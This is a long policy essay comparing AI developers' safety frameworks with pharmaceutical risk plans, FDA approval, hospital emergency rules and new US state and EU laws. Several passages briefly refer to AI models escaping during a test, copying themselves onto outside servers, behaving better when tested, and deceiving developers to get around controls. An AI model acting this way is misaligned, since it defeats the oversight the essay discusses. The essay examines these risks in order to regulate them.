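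The regulation's annex, reproduced on the legal website Lexaris, sets the headings that drug companies must use. It divides every plan into seven parts, and one of these, the safety specification, into eight modules. One module covers groups of patients whom the clinical trials did not study. EMA's *Guidance on the format of the risk management plan (RMP)* is 51 pages long and includes a checklist for the people who write or assess a plan. AI companies have no common template, which is partly why METR and SaferAI had to devise their own criteria to compare the frameworks.

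The plan has to cover three kinds of safety concern, which EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* (2017) explains. An identified risk is a harm that good evidence shows the medicine causes. A potential risk is one that scientists have reason to suspect but can't yet confirm. Missing information is a gap in knowledge, for example about what happens when people take the medicine for many years. If such a gap could matter to patients, the company has to list it in the plan, so it can't leave a subject out just because it has no data.

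EMA's safety committee keeps reviewing the plans long after approval. EMA's *PRAC statistics* (2025) appear to show that the committee reviewed 52 plans in May 2025, 43 of them for medicines already on the market. Companies must update a plan when a regulator asks, when important new information arrives or when they reach a milestone such as the end of a study, according to EMA's *Risk management plans*. Every version has a number and a date. EMA used to publish only a summary of the plan for each medicine it handles centrally, but since 20 October 2023 it has published the main body.

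Companies also write periodic safety reports on medicines in use. These must estimate how many people have taken the medicine, using sales and prescriptions, and describe how actual use differs from the approved use. Since February 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2025) has also required them to describe how the company carried out its safety measures, as well as whether the measures worked. For example, a company might report that it sent every doctor a warning not to prescribe a drug to pregnant women, but that prescriptions to pregnant women stayed the same.

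Anthropic's risk reports are the closest thing in AI to these periodic reports, and they are frequent, at three to six months apart. Anthropic's policy has sections on what the reports contain, how staff prepare them and what the company may redact. But Anthropic wrote those sections and can amend them, and it doesn't need a regulator to accept the result.

### Fixing the test before the result

European rules are especially strict about safety studies that regulators order after a medicine's approval. The study's protocol, written in advance, must give planned dates for starting and finishing data collection and for the final report, and it must justify the study's size. For example, if a medicine causes liver failure in 1 patient in 1,000, a study of 3,000 patients has a 95% chance of including at least one case (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). With only 300 patients the chance is about 26%, so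 finding no cases would be weak evidence that the risk is lower than 1 in 1,000.

The company must enter the protocol in EMA's register before it starts collecting data. If it makes a substantial change later, it has to record the date and the reason. Readers can then compare what the company planned to measure with what it reported.

Clinical trial protocols also fix in advance the outcomes that investigators will measure and the conditions for stopping early. In many large trials, an independent committee watches the results and can recommend a stop. Fixing the outcomes matters because a researcher who measures enough things is likely to find something encouraging by luck. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of looking effective on any one outcome, it has a 64% chance of looking effective on at least one of 20 independent outcomes.

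AI developers have an incentive to choose tests on which a model looks harmless, and most of their frameworks don't specify which tests to use. The frameworks' stopping conditions are also much vaguer than those of a clinical trial.

The standard for medical devices, ISO 14971, deals with a problem closer to the one AI developers face. A device maker often can't estimate how likely a fault is, especially a software fault. The standard still requires the maker's risk management plan to include criteria for accepting risks, including risks whose probability can't be estimated. The maker could decide, for instance, to accept such a risk only if the worst plausible injury is minor or a second, independent safeguard would prevent the injury.

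The frameworks do not state what level of risk is acceptable. One of the better excuses is that nobody can give a reliable probability that a model will help to cause a pandemic. But an AI company could still write down how it will decide when it has no probability. For example, it could refuse to release a model that could plausibly contribute to thousands of deaths unless two independent teams have tried and failed to get past its safeguards.

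England's health service also requires its software suppliers to have a clinical safety case, a hazard log and a named clinical safety officer. A hazard log lists the ways the product could hurt a patient and what the maker has done about each. OpenAI must have something similar internally, because its framework calls for an argument about every plausible route to severe harm that the company knows of. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to publish the list, so outsiders can't look for routes the company has missed. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the nearest equivalent to the clinical safety officer.

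### OpenAI's framework under the European headings

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 is a fair choice for comparison with the European plan, because SaferAI scored only Anthropic's framework higher. The table shows what OpenAI's framework would contribute under each heading of the European plan.

| European heading | What OpenAI's framework provides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Part I: product overview | No particular model, since the framework covers all of them | Empty |
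| Part II: who has the disease and who will take the medicine | Describes novices and experts who might misuse a model, without estimating how many there are | Partly filled |
| Part II: laboratory evidence | Calls for tests with refusals mostly removed and the best tools, but leaves the tests open | Partly filled |
| Part II: how many people took the medicine in trials | Nothing comparable | Empty |
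| Part II: groups the trials did not study | Nothing comparable | Empty |
| Part II: experience since approval | No record of incidents or use | Empty |
| Part II: additional EU requirements, chiefly misuse for illegal purposes | Thresholds for weapons and cyberattack | Filled |
| Part II: identified and potential risks | Three tracked dangers, each with two thresholds | Filled |
| Part II: summary of concerns, including missing information | Five research categories without thresholds, but no search for unknown dangers | Partly filled |
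| Part III: plan for learning more | Research areas and monitoring, without named studies or dates | Partly filled |
| Part IV: plans for studying benefits | Nothing comparable | Empty |
| Part V: measures to reduce risk, and whether they work | Safeguards for each danger, and a duty to set a pass mark for each safeguard, but no pass marks | Partly filled |
| Part VI: public summary | The whole framework is public | Filled |
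| Part VII: annexes, including study protocols | Security practices and examples of safeguards, but no test protocols | Partly filled |

OpenAI's framework fills three of the fourteen headings, partly fills six and leaves five empty. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because a European plan describes one medicine while the framework is a standing policy for every model, and all five empty headings concern a particular product. OpenAI's system cards would supply the product overview and much of the laboratory evidence, and the company has reported accidents such as the one at Hugging Face in separate posts. A reader would need at least three kinds of document to assemble the equivalent of one European plan.

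The partly filled headings are a more serious problem, because most of what they lack belongs in a standing policy. Part V is the clearest example. For Astra, OpenAI could have listed cyberattack as the concern, refusals as one of the measures, and the refusal rate it found in tests. The entry would still have lacked a required rate, set in advance, and a date for checking whether the measured rate had held up in real use. A drug company has to explain in its entry how it will judge whether a measure works, and EMA's committee can object if the explanation is poor.

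OpenAI could fill several of the gaps without any scientific advance. It could publish test protocols, set dates for its studies of the five research categories, and choose pass marks for its safeguards. It would have to keep some details of the tests secret, because a full protocol for a bioweapons test could help an attacker. EMA faces a milder version of this problem and removes personal data and commercial secrets before it publishes a plan.

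Regulators approve a medicine if its benefits outweigh its risks for the patients who will take it, so they need evidence on both. OpenAI's framework covers only risk, and it is hard to judge whether that is a flaw. Leaving out benefits makes the framework simpler and in one way stricter, since OpenAI can't use a large benefit to justify a severe danger. But companies cite benefits when they explain why they build such models, and the framework doesn't require evidence of them.

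### Where the analogy breaks down

A medicine treats a particular condition, and its developer can count the people who have it. Decades of research have also shown doctors which harms to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and there are standard ways to measure liver damage and estimate how often a drug will cause it. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue in *An FDA for AI?* that the kind of regulation the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) practises depends on facts like these, and that general-purpose AI has few of them.

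An AI model is hard to define as a product. A drug's molecule is the same in every pill, but customers can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or build it into a larger system, and each change may alter what it can do. A regulator would have to decide which changes create a new model that needs a new review. If every change counts, the regulator will have far too much to review, but if few do, companies can release a dangerous system as an update to a safe one.

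A trial is also less suited to finding a model's worst harms than a medicine's side effects. Most of a medicine's side effects occur in the patients who take it, so a trial with enough patients will find all but the rarest. The worst harms from a model would come from a very small number of its users and would mostly fall on other people. Suppose one user in ten million wants to build a biological weapon. A trial with 3,000 ordinary users would have a 0.03% chance of including even one such person, and it would need about 30 million users for a 95% chance. This is why AI companies ask experts to play the attacker, which is known as red teaming. Red teaming can show that an attack is possible, but it gives little idea of how often one will happen.

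Red teams also tend to test for what they can imagine. Carpenter and Ezell compare red teaming to pre-2008 stress tests of financial institutions, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. And a model may behave better in a test than in use, whereas a drug's effect on a patient's liver does not depend on whether a regulator will see the results.

AI can also be dangerous before its developer releases it. A drug that fails its trials usually goes unused, and few people would want to steal it. But a thief could run an unreleased AI model, and the company's own staff may use it heavily. The accident at Hugging Face happened during a test, so a regulator that only approved releases would have acted too late. American companies need the FDA's permission before they start testing a new drug on people, and an AI regulator could likewise review a company's precautions before a hazardous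 test or a large training run.

These differences are good reasons for an AI company not to promise a precise number of expected deaths, as a drug company might estimate cases of liver failure, but they don't explain why a plan lacks dates, test protocols, pass marks or a list of what the company doesn't know. The heading for missing information is, if anything, more useful for a general-purpose model than for a drug, because less is known about the model.

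### The argument over an FDA for AI

Several people have proposed going beyond better plans and giving a regulator the power to refuse approval for a model. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and prominent critic of the AI industry, suggested an FDA-like body at a congressional hearing in 2023. Others have called for requiring licences to train models or run large data centres.

Carpenter and Ezell call the FDA's system "approval regulation", under which the regulator requires a company to run tests before it takes a step such as selling a product, then uses the results to decide whether to allow that step. Many rules require tests or disclosure without giving anyone a veto. Combining tests with a veto is more powerful because the company needs particular results to get its product approved, so it runs the tests the way the regulator wants. It also does more testing than it otherwise would,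 since the regulator usually demands stronger evidence than the company would. A company with other products in development has a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator, because it will need approval again.

AI companies' own procedures include testing but don't give anyone outside the company the power to block a release. At OpenAI, the chief executive can accept a risk that the company's safety advisers consider too high. Under approval regulation, people who gain nothing from selling the model would make that decision.

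In a draft of *Lessons from the FDA for AI*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, stresses that review before sale puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, which must show that its product is safe. Under most current rules for AI, the public or an enforcement agency must instead show that a product has done harm. For a harm as large as a pandemic, evidence that comes afterwards is of little use. The institute also warns that approval could turn into "check-box certification" and that the industry could come to dominate its regulator.

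The main objection is that an agency can hardly decide whether a model is safe if nobody knows which tests would show it. Drug regulators often accept a surrogate, a quick measurement that stands in for the outcome they care about, such as tumour shrinkage in place of longer survival. They can later check whether patients whose tumours shrank lived longer. Most tests of dangerous capabilities are also surrogates, but there have been too few catastrophes to check whether a virology test, for example, predicts the outcome it is supposed to predict.

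The history of drug regulation partly answers this objection. The United States began regulating drug safety before the science was mature. It first required evidence of safety before sale in 1938, after elixir sulfanilamide had killed more than a hundred people, and evidence that drugs work in 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in other countries. The methods improved alongside the rules. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that regulation partly created some of the conditions they list. For instance, regulators can see drug companies' trials because the law makes companies register the drugs they are testing. An AI regulator could create some of the conditions for its own work in the same way. But the drug laws grew out of disasters that killed or injured hundreds or thousands of people, and a first AI disaster might be too large to survive and learn from.

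Another objection is that a regulator can't review a model it doesn't know about, and a developer might train one secretly or in another country. For now, training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the firms supplying it could notice, and the cost limits the number of companies a regulator would have to watch. Cheaper training methods would weaken both advantages.

The regulator would also need a large staff. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and banks report hundreds of indicators to them every quarter. METR needed eleven weeks at Anthropic to study one question.

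Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI, but they think a simple copy of the FDA would fit badly and that governments should first learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better tests. This was reasonable in 2024. The case for waiting is weaker now that OpenAI has released Astra despite its Critical rating, when no outside body had the authority to block the release. The tests are still poor, but companies already use them to make release decisions, and a regulator with access to the same results would have at least as much evidence.

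### What approval costs, and whether companies keep to approved plans

Most of the time and money spent on approval goes to the experiments that a company must run beforehand, not to the regulator's deliberations. If a medicine would save 1,000 people a year, a six-month delay also leads to 500 deaths. The delay is still worthwhile if it gives regulators more than a 10% chance of catching a fault that would have killed 5,000 people.

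For AI, the numbers on both sides of this calculation are larger and less certain. A delayed model can't help doctors or the security teams who defend hospitals and power grids, while a dangerous one could do far more damage than any drug. Models also improve so quickly that one would often be obsolete before a review as long as a drug trial was finished. Regulators would need either to use shorter tests or to approve a company's safety procedures in advance and check each model against them. The second option would make the written plan even more important than it is for a drug.

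Approval doesn't guarantee that a company will keep its promises. For drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, companies made 85 commitments to carry out further studies. Five years later they had fulfilled 26 (31%) and submitted 8 for the agency's review, leaving at least 51 outstanding, according to research that Carpenter and Ezell cite. Some of the studies may have been long ones that were not yet due, and the figures don't show whether the delays harmed patients. They also cover only one year's drugs in one country.

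Even so, the record is poor for an industry with a strong regulator, and it counts against the idea that companies will behave well simply because they will need approval again. A company has a strong reason to finish the tests it needs before it can sell a product, and much less reason to hurry once the product is earning money. The frameworks' promises to monitor models after release, and to study dangers that nobody can yet measure, also concern work that does not hold up a sale. If AI companies follow the same pattern, they are most likely to neglect these promises, and a regulator would do well to attach a deadline and a penalty to each.

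## Compared with hospital emergency plans and national health policy

Hospitals and health ministries have to plan for what a whole institution or country will do, often without knowing what will go wrong. AI developers are in a similar position. A drug company, by contrast, plans for one product and can mostly guess its likely side effects.

### What American hospitals must prepare

American hospitals that take part in Medicare or Medicaid, the two main public insurance programmes, must have an emergency preparedness programme. ASPR TRACIE's *Hospital (and Transplant Program) Requirements* (2021), a federal guide, reproduces the rule.

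The hospital first assesses in writing the risks to itself and the surrounding community. The assessment must take an "all-hazards" approach, which means preparing for problems common to many emergencies, such as a power cut, missing staff or a sudden rush of patients. The plan must also specify who takes over if the people in charge are unavailable.

Written procedures cover food, water, emergency power, evacuation and agreements with other hospitals to take patients. A communication plan lists contact details for staff, patients' doctors, nearby hospitals and government emergency officials, and includes another way to communicate if the phones fail.

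The hospital must train new staff, retrain everyone at least every two years, and show that staff know the procedures. It must also test the plan twice a year. One test is normally a full-scale exercise with the local community. The other can be a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an invented emergency. After each test, the hospital must analyse how it did and revise the plan if necessary. If a real emergency makes it activate the plan, it can skip the next full-scale exercise. It must review the whole programme at least every two years.

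Inspectors check all this using guidance from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare. A hospital that fails badly enough can lose its Medicare funding. CMS's *Emergency Preparedness Requirements for Medicare and Medicaid Participating Providers and Suppliers* (2026) estimates that the rule costs about $401 million a year across 17 kinds of health provider. CMS has relaxed the rule where it seemed excessive. Since 2019, outpatient providers have needed only one exercise a year, while hospitals still need two.

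### What AI companies say about emergencies

For its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies which emergency response measures they had in place. The options included a tested ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours, a live drill in the past year, a written plan with a named commander, and government contacts reachable at any hour.

Z.ai, which has no published safety framework, ticked every box and was the only company to report a drill. Its answer gives no date or scenario for the drill, and outsiders can't check it.

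In its answer, OpenAI described formal response plans, thresholds for escalating a problem, response leads and on-call staff. It also said it could quickly withdraw a model worldwide, and had done so in 2025 after an update made GPT-4o too flattering, but it didn't mention any drills. Anthropic instead referred the Institute to its Responsible Scaling Policy and two other sources. The published survey shows no answer to this question from Google DeepMind or Meta.

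Anthropic had promised in its 2025 policy to run exercises for three scenarios: a pause in training, a security incident involving model weights, and a severe jailbreak. Stelling and colleagues scored its incident procedures at 50%, partly because Anthropic said it "will develop" them instead of describing existing ones. It is unclear from Anthropic's survey answer whether the exercises took place.

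OpenAI has taken part in at least one exercise that somebody else organised. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that more than 50 experts from governments and companies spent four hours on a tabletop exercise in June 2024, mainly to practise sharing information about threats. The organisers did not disclose what incident they simulated. A hospital would have had to hold five exercises of its own in the two and a half years since then.

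OpenAI's 30-minute rule for monitoring alarms is the closest published equivalent to a hospital's written procedures, but it covers only a model that misbehaves during training or testing. An all-hazards plan would also cover stolen weights, a customer who gets past the filters, and dangers nobody has thought of. In each case the company needs to know who can shut a model down in the middle of the night, how to cut off its network access and whom to warn. Staff can practise these steps without having predicted the cause, which partly answers critics who complain that the frameworks list only known dangers. The answer is incomplete because no procedure can recall weights that a thief has already copied.

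The comparison is unfair to the companies in one respect. The federal rule doesn't require a hospital to publish its plan, and an AI company has good reason to keep some of its plan secret from potential thieves. A company could therefore be well prepared without the public knowing. However, an inspector reads a hospital's plan and the records of its exercises.

OpenAI wrote new procedures after the accident at Hugging Face, which is much of what the hospital rule requires after a real emergency. But a simulated escape might have revealed, without a real accident, that nobody was monitoring that kind of test.

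The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, accepts the argument for practising incident response. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) advises that organisations with playbooks and tested escalation procedures are better placed than those that improvise under pressure. The paper describes the field as still "nascent" and doesn't report any exercise by the Forum's members, which include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, suggests scenarios to start with, including model theft and a compromised training pipeline.

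### Judging a national health strategy

Foreign donors want to know whether a poorer country's national health strategy is good enough to support. Each donor used to do its own assessment. The Joint Assessment of National Health Strategies (JANS) replaces these with a single assessment led by the country. Walford, who reviewed early experience with JANS, says the assessment team should have a strong independent element and include civil society.

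UHC2030's *JANS tool and guidelines* lists five things to assess in a national health strategy: the analysis of the situation, the process that produced the strategy, its costs and budget, how it will be carried out, and how results will be monitored. Assessors report strengths and weaknesses rather than giving a pass or fail, and the government can use their findings to revise the strategy.

The detailed criteria are in IHP+'s *Évaluation conjointe des stratégies et plans de santé nationaux* (2013), and those on funding are especially demanding. The strategy needs cost estimates based on sound methods and a realistic forecast of income. If the money might run short, the government has to explain what it would fund first, for instance by setting separate targets for high, low and likely levels of funding. The criteria also require high-level political debate of the strategy and budget, for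 example in parliament. WHO's *Estimating cost implications of a national health policy, strategy or plan* explains that people can't sensibly discuss whether a plan is affordable until someone has costed it.

Rich countries do the same with individual reforms. In March 2017, the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that a Republican bill to replace much of Obamacare would reduce deficits by $337 billion over ten years and leave 24 million more people uninsured by 2026. Both sides argued over these figures while the bill was still a draft. Republican leaders withdrew it that month. The House passed an amended version in May, but the effort failed in the Senate.

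### The companies' proposals under the same headings

The table applies the five headings to the law Dario Amodei outlined in November 2026 and to the capability limits Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed the same day.

| Heading | Amodei's proposed law | Altman and Brockman's limits |
|---|---|---|
| Situation analysis | Estimates the leads between companies and countries, but describes the risk only in words | Ties the first limit to whether people can still monitor models |
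| Process | The head of one company wrote it and published it for others to criticise | OpenAI's leaders wrote it, and Anthropic has replied with data |
| Costs and budget | Would need estimates for the agency's staff and for a 60–90-day wait | Hard to cost until someone sets the limits |
| Implementation | A qualified agency could extend the wait, and governments could block a model | Doesn't specify who decides or what happens to a company that breaks a limit |
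| Monitoring | Evaluators inside the companies, and audits | Perplexity and other measures, with no levels set |

Amodei's outline does fairly well on implementation and monitoring. The companies' earlier calls for a conditional pause would do much worse, because the companies did not define the main terms.

Anthropic (2026) also published a set of policy proposals in June, and says it is more confident in some parts than in others. It encourages policymakers to adapt the proposals to their own "capacity and authority". That is sensible advice, but a government's capacity is one of the main things a joint assessment would examine.

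Health assessors would probably object most to the budgets. OpenAI told the Institute that its foundation would invest at least $1 billion within a year, with making society resilient to AI as a core focus. But assessors would want to see a list of activities with the cost of each.

It is reasonable to expect companies to propose a budget for the new agency, even though governments would run it, because the companies know best how long their models take to test and a rough estimate isn't difficult. If the agency had to answer ten questions a year at each of six companies, and each question took the eleven weeks that METR needed at Anthropic, the work would take one team 660 weeks, or about 13 teams working all year. Legislators could then debate whether ten questions are too many.

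### The complaint that nobody has a plan

In a 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin of the career advice group 80,000 Hours, the journalist Ezra Klein predicted that AI regulation would follow an accident. He argued that legislators would then use whatever ideas were available, so people who worried about AI needed to have detailed proposals, already tested by critics, "on the shelf".

Klein then asked Wiblin who in Congress had the best package of proposals. Wiblin liked the idea of requiring companies to make their models easier to interpret, but said he didn't follow American policy closely enough to choose a package. Klein found this typical, because he had friends who thought AI might kill everyone but couldn't say which members of Congress were working on it. Wiblin lived in London, so his answer is weak evidence by itself. But he agreed with Klein's main point, and argued that people should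 spend less time winning over doubters and more time working out concrete ideas.

Klein made a similar complaint in 2025 to Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI. Klein asked why, if AI was going to transform the world within two or three years, hardly anyone could explain what to do about it apart from restricting computer chip exports.

Buchanan answered that seeing a technology coming was consistent with not having a "14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. He said a government should understand what it is doing before it acts. He defended the export controls as sensible early on, whatever happened later, because they gained time. He also said the administration had built institutions, such as the AI Safety Institute, so that its successors could act.

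Buchanan is right that a forecast doesn't oblige anyone to have a detailed programme, and a bad law passed in a hurry could do real damage. But hospitals have to write emergency plans without knowing which disaster they will face. Uncertainty is a good reason to plan for several possibilities, and the years he said he had no plan for begin next month. The institutions he mentioned are a start, but their staff would still need to know what to do if, say, a company reported that a model had copied itself onto outside servers.

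### Plan A

The AI Futures Project has since tried to write such a plan. *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) is a long scenario that describes, year by year, what the group thinks governments should do. In it, the United States and China agree to ban the most dangerous kinds of AI research and make the rest public, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the project, explained the method, which he calls "scenario scrutiny", to Lawfare in August. It involves writing out what would happen if people carried out a plan, because many plans that sound good turn out not to work when this is done.

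The method has already exposed one weakness in Plan A. Almost nothing important happens in the scenario before the deal with China. Kokotajlo now thinks that serious domestic regulation should come first, because it would be easier to achieve and would make the deal more likely. However, the scenario assumes that the government does what Plan A recommends, so it tests whether the plan makes sense but reveals little about whether anyone will adopt it.

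Séb Krier, who once worked for the British government, objects to the idea of making a big plan in advance. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes his criticisms at length. Krier thinks that so much detail creates a false sense of coherence, and that real government strategies leave options open. He prefers trial and error, with precautions for a few risks such as biological weapons.

The authors reply that the Allies' plans for Normandy also went wrong almost at once, but that invading without a plan would have been hopeless. They say writing the scenario forced them to give up ideas that turned out to contradict each other. They also argue that Plan A allows more trial and error than the current race because it adds ten years for experimenting.

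That last reply depends on the deal with China, on which Krier's criticism is stronger. He points out that most of the reasons Plan A gives China to sign assume that the plan will work, and that it doesn't explain what happens to Taiwan. The reply is that China will come to see how badly the present race is going for it. That may happen, but a plan that depends this much on one government changing its mind needs a fallback. Krier also worries that the plan's inspections would catch countries that cheat but not governments that abuse their new powers. The reply to this is that the American government can already look inside data centres, and that Plan A would let everyone else do so too.

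Krier compares the plan's chain of disputed assumptions to a bet made with borrowed money. If a plan needs five things to go right, and each has an independent 70% chance, it has only a 17% chance of succeeding. This is a good argument against relying on one path, but not against working out the details. The details allowed Krier to single out the plan's tax on persuasion by AI as absurd, and the authors admitted that they didn't much like their solution.

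Plan A shows that people can already plan in enough detail to find mistakes, though nobody can yet write a reliable timetable to 2040. A government could get much of the benefit from a shorter plan for the next two years, with a few branches for different events and a decision about who acts in each.

### When good plans fail

In October 2019, the Global Health Security Index scored 195 countries on their preparedness for epidemics. The United States came first, with 83.5 out of 100, and Britain second, with 77.9. Covid-19 appeared within months. The United States recorded more than a million deaths, and Britain also did worse than many countries with much lower scores.

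Abbey and colleagues (2020) found that the index did not predict how well a group of mostly rich countries responded in the early months of the pandemic. The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (*The Lancet*, 2022) compared 177 countries up to September 2021 and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and rates of infection or death, even after adjusting for differences such as age. Infections were lower where people trusted their government and one another.

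Ledesma and colleagues (2023), some of whom had helped to produce the index, later found that better-prepared countries did tend to have fewer deaths after adjusting for age and using estimates of excess deaths to allow for cases that countries had missed. Under-reporting can hide such a pattern. If two countries each lose 1,000 people per million, but one records 90% of the deaths and the other 30%, the country with better records appears to have three times the death rate.

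A plan can fail even after it has been tested in an exercise, as Britain's pandemic plan did. In 2016 the government simulated a severe flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that its plans were not good enough. It had still not made many of the recommended changes when Covid-19 arrived. The official inquiry found in 2024 that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic because its strategy was designed for flu. An AI company that practises only for a cyberattack could be similarly unprepared for other emergencies.

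These results are a reason for caution about high scores for AI frameworks. The index measured what countries had available, but couldn't measure whether their leaders would use it in time. SaferAI's scores have the same limitation. A low score is more informative, because a company without a stopping procedure will have to invent one during the emergency.

Companies that monitor their models carefully will find and report more incidents, much as countries with good records reported more deaths, so counting accidents isn't a simple alternative. Graders could learn more by asking for evidence from practice, such as how long a company took to withdraw a model in its last drill, what went wrong, and whether it had fixed the problem by the next drill.

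## What the law requires of a published plan

AI companies wrote their first safety frameworks voluntarily, but since 2025 the European Union and three American states have adopted rules about what a framework must cover.

### Four sets of rules

California's SB 53, reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework.

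The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights, responses to incidents, and risks from models that the company's own staff use. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification.

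The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025, but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version, which Hochul signed in March 2026, follows California's law closely. The two states' framework requirements differ by a few words that could matter, because a company in New York must describe "in detail" how it handles each of the ten subjects. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a law firm's summary, nevertheless calls the requirements identical.

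Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. It is the first state to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Under the state Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied" with the law's requirements on frameworks. The company may not make the auditor's pay depend on the result.

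The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives them one way to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon have signed the whole Code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta is not listed as a signatory, so it has to show compliance another way.

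The table's column for Illinois follows the Senate's version of the bill.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration in January 2027, frameworks and audits in January 2028 | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 |
| Who needs a framework | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Same as California | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk |
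| What it must contain | The company's approach to ten subjects | The same ten subjects, "in detail" | Same as California | Measurable risk tiers, safeguards for each tier, forecasts of when models will pass the next tier, and who is responsible |
| What the company must publish | The framework, reasons for changes, and a report with each new model | Same as California | Same as California, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where publication is necessary to assess or reduce risk |
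| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who enforces | Attorney General | Attorney General, with an office that can write detailed rules | Attorney General | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

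The American penalties are small relative to the revenue of the companies they cover. California's maximum is $1 million, which is 0.2% of the $500 million in revenue above which a company needs a framework. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the European maximum would be $300 million, or 300 times California's. Late amendments cut California's maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the state legislature. An earlier draft, which a committee of the California State Assembly analysed, would also have required annual audits from 2030, but the final law does not.

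In all three states, smaller developers of frontier models must also report incidents, but only large developers can be penalized for failing to do so.

The states also define a reportable incident narrowly. It must involve one of the following:

- theft of, or tampering with, model weights that leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophe, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident;
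- loss of control that leads to death or injury;
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

If nobody was injured, a break-in like the one at Hugging Face could qualify only under the last heading. The state would have to decide whether the model had deceived its developer or merely found a weakness in the controls. The law also excludes deception during a test the company designed to provoke it. A company could therefore reasonably conclude that it didn't need to report a serious accident.

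### Holding companies to their own words

None of the three states sets a level of acceptable risk, prescribes a test or forbids the release of a dangerous model. A company must cover the ten subjects, but it decides what to promise on each. The state can then penalise a company that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework".

This makes some voluntary promises enforceable, which is an advance, but it also makes precise promises legally riskier for a company than vague ones.

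Suppose a company is choosing between two ways of wording the same commitment:

- **Exact:** "We will test each new model for help with biological weapons within 14 days of the end of training. We will not release it unless it refuses at least 98% of the 1,000 requests in our test set."
- **Loose:** "We will test new models for help with biological weapons at appropriate intervals. We will not release a model unless our safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk."

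The company finishes training the model on 1 March and tests it on 29 March. The model refuses 940 of the 1,000 requests, and the company releases it in April.

Under the exact version, the company tested two weeks late and released a model that answered 60 forbidden requests, when it had promised no more than 20. The Attorney General could prove both breaches with two dates and the test results. In California, the maximum penalty would be $2 million if the court counted two violations, but the amount depends on how serious they were, so the penalty for a late test might be very small.

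Under the loose version, the Attorney General would have to show that four weeks was not an "appropriate" interval and that a 94% refusal rate did not "sufficiently" reduce the risk. The company could call experts to testify that its filters would catch most of the remaining requests. The state could win only by persuading a court on a scientific question that specialists dispute.

The loose version is not a complete defence, and the exact one has a gap of its own.

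| What the company did | Exact version | Loose version |
|---|---|---|
| Ran no tests | Clear breach | Clear breach |
| Tested after 28 days | Clear breach | Disputable |
| Released the model with 94% refusals | Clear breach | Disputable |
| Released the model with 98% refusals, after deciding internally that it was still too dangerous | No breach | Breach, with the company's own records as evidence |

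In the last case, a company that had made only the exact promise could release a model it knew to be dangerous, because the model had passed the test. A good framework would therefore contain both a numerical limit that outsiders can check and a general promise to hold a model back if the company thinks it is dangerous despite passing. But a lawyer whose only aim was to avoid penalties would advise leaving out the limit, or making it so lenient that the model was sure to pass.

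A company can also change a promise before breaking it. If it expected to miss the 14-day deadline, it could extend the deadline to 30 days, test the model, and publish the change with a justification afterwards, because California requires no advance notice. The change wouldn't excuse a deadline that the company had already missed.

### Whether companies respond to the incentive

Vague frameworks are older than these laws. OpenAI adopted its requirement to "sufficiently" minimise risk in April 2025, and xAI weakened its promise to notify the police that August, the month before California's SB 53 became law. SB 53 can't have caused wording that companies were already using, though they may have seen regulation coming. It does give them a further reason not to improve that wording.

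OpenAI's documents show that it can matter a lot where a company puts a promise. OpenAI's rule for halting development at the Critical level is in its Preparedness Framework but not in the Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote for regulators. Its most exact promise, the 30-minute rule for monitoring alarms, is in a blog post.

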